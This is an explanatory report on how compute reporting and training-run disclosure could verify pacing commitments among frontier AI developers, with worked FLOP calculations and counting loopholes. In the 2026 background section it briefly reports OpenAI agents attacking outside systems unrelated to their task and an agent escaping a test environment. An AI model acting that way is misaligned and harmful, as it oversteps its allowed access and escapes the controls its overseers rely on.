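# Compute reporting and training-run disclosure as a way to verify commitments among frontier AI developers

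## What developers might promise each other and what would have to be checked

In compute reporting, an AI developer tells others how much computing it uses and for what. The report may go to a government, an auditor, a rival or the public, and may cover one model, one training run or the whole company. During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development might have to slow down. None of them wants to slow down alone, so each would need evidence that the others were keeping to the same limits. Compute figures could be one source of that evidence.

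### Chips, compute and training

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Among American companies, the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model is a very large collection of numbers together with a procedure for turning an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer finds those numbers by training. A program gives the model an example, measures how far off the output was, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, then repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

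Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. AI chips, most famously Nvidia's, do many of these operations at once, and developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres. "Compute" is the field's word for the work these chips do. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A chip running at a steady 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 such chips would take 29 days.

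Some reports use chip-hours instead. One chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Chip-hours are easier to count because they require only the number of chips and how long each one ran, but a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one.

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, and it usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader (often another program) rewards good results, which makes the behavior that led to them more likely. A developer can put the same base model through reinforcement learning several times and release several products from it, and whether this counts as one run or several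 depends on how a run is defined.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Inference includes both answering customers and working for the company's own researchers, who now hand much of their programming and experimenting to AI. Broadly the same chips can do all of these jobs, and a company can quickly move them from one job to another. A count of a company's chips therefore shows how much computing it could do but not what it is using the chips for.

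### What companies promised or proposed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, which they said the world lacks, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

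In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei wanted time for safety work to catch up, and thought that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. By pacing, he meant that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training stops.

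Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company with employee-like access; common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for the others. The evaluators are the most important part of the essay for this report, because Amodei described them as the step that would make any pacing commitment verifiable. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also conceded that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

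The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories beside President Donald Trump: the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), together with Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

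- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people

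None of the four commitments mentions compute or limits the speed of development. An auditor under the Accord could certify that a company's monitoring works while the company trains a model of any size. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, which at least gives them a place to negotiate something stricter. Otherwise the Accord is a weak commitment device, because it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

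On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced voluntary steps Anthropic was taking, two of which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and after training any model that "advances the frontier" it would wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

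The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. They favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier in a call for common limits. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

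OpenAI reportedly paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and hurt its competitive position by doing so. If a rival had been asked to match that pause, an announcement alone would hardly have been enough. The rival would have wanted records showing which models OpenAI had stopped training, for how long, and how it used the freed chips.

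### Four kinds of promise

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have worked through the options in more detail than the companies have. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction. They wrote with government regulation in mind, but companies could make most of the same promises to each other. Their options, the companies' own proposals and draft international agreements on AI together contain four kinds of promise, each of which would require checking a different figure.

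**A ceiling on the size of a run.** A company promises not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of compute, say 10^27 FLOP. Its rival needs to see the training compute of each large run, its dates, and the number and type of chips used, so that it can check the total against what those chips could have done in that time. The advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, so it can tell in advance whether the run would break the promise. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so a ceiling that limits every developer this year may limit none of them in three years unless the parties lower it.

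Developers might promise to **cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research**, meaning work that makes models more capable, as opposed to serving customers or narrow safety work. Lifland and colleagues describe setting the cap indirectly, through minimums for other uses. For example, a company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Raising the minimum for outside customers to 100% would amount to a pause, because no compute would be left for training.

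They also saw that auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects are plausibly both. Their rule would therefore require the company to publish all code and outputs from the safety portion, with limited exceptions, and an auditor would only have to confirm that it had done so. A company that used the safety portion for capabilities research would be giving its competitors the results.

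Here the rival needs to know the company's total compute over a period and how that total was divided among uses. A percentage alone is a poor measure of research speed, because a company that doubles its chips can double its research compute while research's share stays at 5%.

**A delay before a new model is used inside the company** is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. The only working example is Anthropic's 14-day delay, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only after a much longer delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training.

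For this promise, the rival needs two dates more than it needs quantities: the day training ended and the day the model was first used for capabilities research. Both dates are hard to define. Developers save unfinished versions of a model during training, and if researchers are already using one of these, a wait that starts when training ends delays them little. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, the wait also exempts Anthropic's safety and security staff, who may use the new model during the 14 days. A rival would therefore also want a log of internal use that lists the model, team and purpose of each job, and would again have to tell safety work from capabilities work. Compute figures help a little, since heavy internal use of a new model takes up chips, but they don't show what the chips were used for.

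A developer could make a related promise to postpone the start of a run, as Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. This is simpler to check, since the rival needs a start date and some assurance that no comparable run was going on under another name.

**A limit on measured ability.** This is what Altman and Brockman propose, and Parekh describes Amodei's fifth principle in similar terms, as capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. The rival needs a score for the most capable model the company has, whether or not the public can use it, on a test that both sides take under the same conditions. If the score is perplexity, the calculation runs as follows. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text it has not seen; the tester averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities and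 undoes the logarithm at the end:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

where N is the number of pieces and pᵢ the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower is better, so a ceiling on ability would be a floor under perplexity. Lifland and colleagues would rather use an index that merges many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and would keep some of the tests private so that companies could not prepare for them.

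Of the four, this promise comes closest to what people fear, but it is also the hardest to keep by planning, because a developer learns the score only after it has used much of the compute. Compute would serve as a cross-check, since a company that reports a modest score after an enormous run would need to explain why the score is so low.

Lifland and colleagues prefer a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by outside assessors. They admit that such assessments are subjective and that the scheme would need more preparation. Rival developers would also have to trust the assessors' judgement, because they would have no figure to look up.

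### Three tests for a reported figure

Whichever promise the companies choose, a rival needs to know whether the figures it receives are true. Nobody can determine training compute by examining a finished model, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove a false date. A company could also make its scores misleading by submitting a weakened version of its best model for testing. An evaluator embedded in the company could check the logs and confirm a figure without passing on the secrets behind it, though the rival would then have to trust the evaluator.

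Every line of a report can be accurate and the report can still be incomplete. Imagine a company with a million chips, which supply 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It reports that 36 million of these, or 5%, went to capabilities research, and this matches its records. But it also rents 100,000 chips from another firm, uses them only for capabilities research, and leaves them out of the report. Those chips add 72 million chip-hours, so the real share is 108 million out of 792 million, or nearly 14%. Reports under a ceiling on run size can be incomplete in the same way if a company omits a run that it abandoned or never released, as can reports under a limit on ability if it leaves out a model that only its own staff can use.

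The remaining test is whether both sides define the figure the same way. Suppose two companies agree to report every run above 10^26 FLOP, and each spends 8 × 10^25 on pretraining a model and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. One treats the two stages as a single run and reports 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The other counts two runs, both under the threshold, and reports nothing. Only the first appears to have trained a large model, although neither company has lied or hidden any chips.

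## How the compute of a training run is counted

Those two companies had agreed on a threshold but not on how to count compute towards it. A hypothetical training run shows how much the counting rules matter. A company pretrains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The company uses 30,000 chips for 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

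One standard way to count the compute of a training run starts from the model and its data, and the other starts from the chips.

### Counting from the model and its data

Training takes each token through the model twice. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes two operations for each active parameter. The chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter, then adds the product to a running sum.

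In the backward pass, the program works out how to correct the model. It has to find two things for each parameter: how the error would change if the parameter changed, and how it would change if the incoming number changed, so that the correction can carry on to earlier parts of the model. Each of these again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. Together the passes cost six:

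training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the invented run, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparison of each token with the other tokens in the same text, which takes more compute as texts get longer. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be larger for a model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

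The word "active" matters more, because many models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. N should therefore include only the parameters that process a given token. Suppose the invented model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 400 billion of them for each token. Putting the full 2 trillion into the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the correct figure.

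### Counting from the chips

The hardware method needs no information about the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. For Nvidia's H100, it is close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Real workloads fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20–60% for training language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which explains how the research group fills its database of AI models, gives 30–50% for large runs.

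At 40% utilization, the total for the hypothetical run is 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8 × 10^6) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as before. The run uses 30,000 chips for 2,222 hours, or about 67 million chip-hours.

The two methods rarely agree this closely for real training runs. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to use both, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Utilisation is a weak point of the hardware method. A rival who knew only the chip type and the 67 million chip-hours would have to guess utilisation. A guess of 30% would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a guess of 50% would give 1.2 × 10^26, so the rival could not tell whether the run had crossed 10^26.

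A reported utilisation figure is not always enough to determine a run's compute. *Thomson* (2026), a model report that follows the European Union's hardware-based method, uses utilisation figures of 85% for continued pretraining, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. The 85% is so far above the usual range that the developer may have measured how often the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did. At 85%, the invented run's 67 million chip-hours would count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

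There is no agreement on which method is better. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, because it is simple and companies usually regard chip data as less sensitive than the size of their models and datasets. But they also suggest that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean. For rivals who don't trust each other, comparing the two figures is probably more useful than averaging them, because a company that wanted to understate a run would have to falsify its chip logs and its model description by the same factor.

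A gap between the two figures can have a legitimate cause, though. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything would add a second forward pass, raising the count from six operations per parameter to eight. The invented run would then take 1.28 × 10^26 operations. The Frontier Model Forum leaves recomputation out of the total because it saves memory and does not make the model more capable.

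### Why chip-hours and FLOP come apart

Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and halving the bits in each number typically doubles how many operations a chip can do per second. If the company trained the invented model with 8-bit numbers at a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and still achieved 40% utilisation, it would need only 33 million chip-hours, or about 46 days on the 30,000 chips.

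The FLOP total would stay at 9.6 × 10^25, because the model would do the same multiplications and additions with lower-precision numbers. The Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI both count each operation once, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that, at the same FLOP total, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

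An inspector who saw 33 million chip-hours and assumed 16-bit arithmetic would calculate 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, half the true total, so the logs have to record the number format. If an agreement set its ceiling in chip-hours, a company could train with up to twice as many operations by switching formats, and newer chips would allow still more.

Utilisation also changes within a run. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, gives 21% of peak speed for pretraining, and 14% and 8% for two later phases on longer texts. For the final stages, it reports about 4,000 chip-hours and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which implies utilisation of roughly 8%. Applying the pretraining figure to those hours would overstate their FLOP by a factor of about 2.6. The report attributes this low utilisation to frequent synchronisation, small batches and the need to generate text piece by piece.

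### What to include in the run

The count so far covers only pretraining. At 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical run is 4% short of 10^26, so adding 10% brings it to 1.056 × 10^26. Each row below separately adds one item to the original 9.6 × 10^25.

| What the count adds | Invented amount | FLOP added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | the model writes 3 trillion tokens and learns from them | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^26 |
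| Synthetic data | another model, with 800 billion active parameters, writes 15 trillion of the training tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.20 × 10^26 |
| A teacher model's predictions | a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters processes all 40 trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.76 × 10^26 |
| The teacher's predictions and its own training | the teacher also trained on 40 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10^26 | 4.16 × 10^26 |
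| A rollback | the company repeats 10 days of training | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 |
| An abandoned first attempt | the company stops halfway and starts again | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| Preparatory experiments | 4.6 times as much as the final run | 4.4 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

**Reinforcement learning** takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model must first generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, eight in all. Some methods also run a fixed reference copy of the model over the text to keep the trained model from drifting too far from that copy, which brings the total to ten.

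Counting only the six training operations could put a run below a threshold it would otherwise exceed. If the invented model generated 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, its total would be 9.96 × 10^25 FLOP without the generation and 1.008 × 10^26 with it. In other systems, generating the data takes almost all the compute. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, where choosing a move took about 500 times as many operations as training on that move.

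The gap is wider in chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an account of how the Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo 3 models, reports that the chips updating the model during reinforcement learning sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to generate text. If the invented company's reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilisation, it would add 10% to the FLOP but 40%, or 27 million chip-hours, to the chip time.

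An earlier paper by Heim and Koessler (2024), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for leaving everything after pretraining out of the count, partly because it used much less compute. That argument has since weakened. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with policy writers at Google DeepMind, says pretraining once made up 90–99% of training compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning already took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. Compute for this kind of training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and Epoch AI thought it could soon exceed pretraining compute.

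The figures published in 2026 vary enormously:

- For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the stages specific to that model, mostly reinforcement learning, took about 8% of the chip-hours in the final training.
- *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 chip-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined, which puts reinforcement learning at 84% of the total.
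- Cursor's *Composer* page puts 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, a coding model, in the company's own additional training and reinforcement learning.

The two high figures are not directly comparable. CantoneseLLM's developers started from an existing model and left its original pretraining out of their comparison. Cursor also started from an existing model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but appears to count Moonshot's work in the remaining 15%. Cursor's 85% also includes continued pretraining, so the share of reinforcement learning alone is lower. None of these figures establishes the share at a leading developer that trains its own base model. If reinforcement learning there now uses as much compute as pretraining, a count that covers only pretraining leaves out half of the run's compute.

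Counting every operation equally may also understate how much reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though Epoch AI guesses that the additional training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer when it answers. Tools such as web search raise ability further without any training compute. Epoch AI concludes that training compute is still useful for identifying models that need a closer look, but that tests are needed to establish what those models can do.

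**Synthetic data** is training text written by another model. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for phi-4, which relied on it unusually heavily, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and the table uses the same ratio. The EU AI Act's guidance mentions synthetic data generation, while Epoch AI excludes it from the simple totals it compiles. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude data that other models could also train on. Otherwise, they argue, a company that generates its own data would report more compute than one that buys the same data. Excluding such data is reasonable for comparing models, but in an agreement between rivals it would let a company move a growing part of the work into data generation and report none of it.

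In **distillation**, a smaller student model learns to copy the predictions of a larger teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability at 3% of the compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly this way. A count could include only the student's training, add the compute used to run the teacher over the training text, or add the teacher's own training as well. For the invented run, the third count is more than four times the first. Erben and colleagues favour counting the student's training and the teacher's predictions, which comes to 1.76 × 10^26 FLOP.

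Under a ceiling on run size, leaving out the teacher's training matters less than it appears from the table, as long as the company trained the teacher while the agreement was in force. The company would then have to report the teacher's training separately, and its 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed a ceiling of 10^26. The loophole remains if the company trained the teacher before the agreement began, or if someone else trained it.

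**Failed and restarted runs** produce different totals under the two counting methods. If training goes wrong and the company returns to a copy of the model saved ten days earlier, the formula still gives 40 trillion tokens and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the chip logs show 103 days of work, including the ten discarded. Routine hardware faults waste much less compute. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, which lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%. Whole failed attempts can add far more. They raised the total for CantoneseLLM's reinforcement learning from 1,697 to 2,472 chip-hours, an increase of 46%.

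Developers decide for themselves what to count as part of a training run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has a table of chip-hours that covers only the "released lineage" and leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. For one stage, however, the same table counts all the time the developer had the cluster reserved, including start-up and recovery from faults.

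The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues both exclude discarded versions, since nothing from them goes directly into the finished model. That makes sense for judging how capable a model might be, but it would mislead a rival who wants to know how much training a company did. The company with the abandoned first attempt would report 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP after using 1.44 × 10^26.

Including **preparatory experiments** changes the total the most. Before a large run, developers test data mixtures, settings and methods on a smaller scale. Morrison and colleagues measured 1.49 million chip-hours for the final Olmo 3 runs and 6.85 million for development, which includes experiments and failed runs, so development made up 82% of the total. These figures exclude another 4.87 million hours used to generate synthetic data on a different type of chip. Development's share was 68.5% for pretraining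 and above 90% for every later stage, because the final runs in those stages are short and developers try many versions first.

Company finances also suggest that final runs use a minority of research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. At those ratios, the total research compute behind the invented run, including the run itself, would be between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

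Those totals are probably too high, as is the 5.4 × 10^26 in the table. They are based on spending or chip-hours, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so experiments account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending or chip-hours. It is also unclear which model an experiment's compute should count toward, since an experiment that shows how to filter data may help every model the company trains for years. Morrison and colleagues suggest that developers should at least publish a multiplier alongside the figure for the final run. This would be easy to add, and a sudden change in the multiplier would give rivals a reason to ask questions.

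Any rule also needs an error tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would exempt techniques from detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. A 20% allowance is fair for a regulator deciding which models to examine, but under a fixed ceiling between rivals, it would let the invented company leave out all of its reinforcement learning and report a total below 10^26.

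### One base model, several releases

Suppose the company makes three products from the invented base model, putting each through reinforcement learning on 3 trillion tokens of its own. The chips perform 9.6 × 10^25 operations for the base and 9.6 × 10^24 for each product, or 1.25 × 10^26 in all. The company could report this in at least four ways:

- It includes the base in every product's total. Three models appear, each at 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP, and anyone who adds them up gets 3.17 × 10^26, about two and a half times the compute it used.
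- It includes the base only in the first product's total. The second and third appear at 9.6 × 10^24, as though they were small models.
- It treats pretraining and each round of reinforcement learning as separate runs, and none of the four reaches 10^26.
- It reports only the best product made from each base model in a six-month period, as the Frontier Model Forum proposes. One model appears, at 1.056 × 10^26.

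The right way to count depends on what a rival wants to judge. To judge what a model might be able to do, the rival needs a total that includes the base model, since most of the ability may come from there. To judge how much computing the company did, the rival needs to count the base only once, as Denain and Wu do. The larger Olmo 3 base model took 1.12 million chip-hours, and turning it into the version that follows instructions without long reasoning took only another 7,128. A report that listed just the new work for each release would show only those 7,128 chip-hours for that version.

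Compute is harder to count when a company combines several finished models into one. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, joined as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, should count as 10^26. They suggest counting only the largest component, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities, though they admit developers could use the rule to hide compute. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a company could train ten models with 9 × 10^25 each, join them, and report a model that complies.

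## Estimates made from outside the companies

Most leading developers don't publish the size of their newest models or the number of chips used to train them. A rival who doubts a reported figure therefore lacks most of the inputs for both counting methods and must rely on public evidence, such as an executive's remark, a satellite image or a test score. Epoch AI has done this in a database of more than 3,700 models.

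### Working backwards to a single run

If a developer has published a figure, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the parameters and training tokens, and falls back on chips and time. ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020, shows where the guesses come in. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation:

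2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

For later models, outsiders have to guess even the number of chips. To estimate the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI looked at Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Satellite images and another group's estimate suggested 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, those ranges give a total between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

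Researchers can also estimate compute from the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour at the time, so if the cost was $30 million, it would have bought 15 million chip-hours, or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. With prices from $1.50 to $3 and utilisation from 30% to 50%, the estimate could range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and "a few tens" is vague, which adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

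When Epoch AI has no usable information about a model's chips or cost, it estimates training compute from benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the unknown model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error it lists was for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, whose estimate was too high by a factor of 4.6.

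That average probably makes the method look better than it would be on today's leading models. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on thinking for longer when they answer. Epoch AI also avoids applying it to much newer models than those used to fit the curves, because better training methods would make them appear to have used more compute than they did. If companies agreed to limit measured ability, an estimate based on test scores would not be an independent check on those scores.

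The methods can also give different estimates for the same model. Epoch AI used benchmarks to estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of the lowest figure from the Goodyear evidence. If OpenAI had promised to stay under 10^26 FLOP, only the Goodyear figures would indicate that it had broken the promise.

### What a factor of 30 does to a ceiling

Epoch AI grades its entries by how much it had to assume, and each grade stands for a 90% interval:

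- **Confident** means within a factor of 3. Figures that developers report directly get this grade, as do estimates in which only utilisation is a guess.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a small medical model whose developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the answer fourfold.
- **Speculative** means within a factor of 31. These estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for things like training time and hardware. Epoch AI names GPT-4 as an example, because its evidence was secondhand reporting.

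An entry's grade reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate can be more certain than the grade indicates.

Our World in Data, a research and statistics site, charts these estimates alongside the few figures that developers have reported themselves. Most points on the chart are indirect estimates, and *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) warns that these can be off by a factor of 30 or more. A summary of the article, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), says that about half the models are missing from the chart because researchers cannot produce any estimate for them. The missing models are mostly frontier models. On a separate timeline of the leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a crude estimate.

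The three call on AI companies to publish their training compute, which they say the companies already track and could release immediately. They want the figures mainly to learn how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods, rather than to check promises between rivals. Methods could keep improving without the limits that chip factories and power supplies place on compute.

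Errors this large make an outside estimate of little use to a rival checking a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the estimate puts a run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the ceiling. If it could be off by a factor of 30 either way, the true figure lies between 1.7 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is anywhere from less than 2% of the ceiling to 15 times the ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for each grade. Its last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

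| Grade | Compliance is fairly sure if the estimate is below | A breach is fairly sure if the estimate is above | Chance of a breach if the estimate is 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 15% |
| Likely | 10^25 | 10^27 | 31% |
| Speculative | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 37% |

Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 put only two models' training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, was speculative, so the true figure could easily have been below 10^26. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, had the list's best precision grade, and the true figure was almost certainly above 10^26. Epoch AI was confident about Grok-3 partly because xAI and Elon Musk had spoken publicly about its training, and a company that meant to break a compute ceiling would presumably say less.

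### Totals for whole companies

A company's whole stock of chips (its fleet) is easier to estimate than the compute used in any one training run, because a few manufacturers sell most AI chips, data centres need a lot of power, and companies that raise money have to tell investors what they spend. Epoch AI expresses fleet sizes in H100-equivalents, converting each type of chip according to its peak speed relative to an H100's.

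Outside researchers can use chip sales to estimate the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest amounts to millions of H100-equivalents, and a developer that secretly rented 100,000 of them would be using less than 1% of the world total.

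Electrical power provides more information about a single company. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at about that time. It then divides the added power by the amount each type of chip draws, including its share of the server and other equipment, which is about 1,450 watts for an H100.

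Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, which cover research, training and inference:

| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
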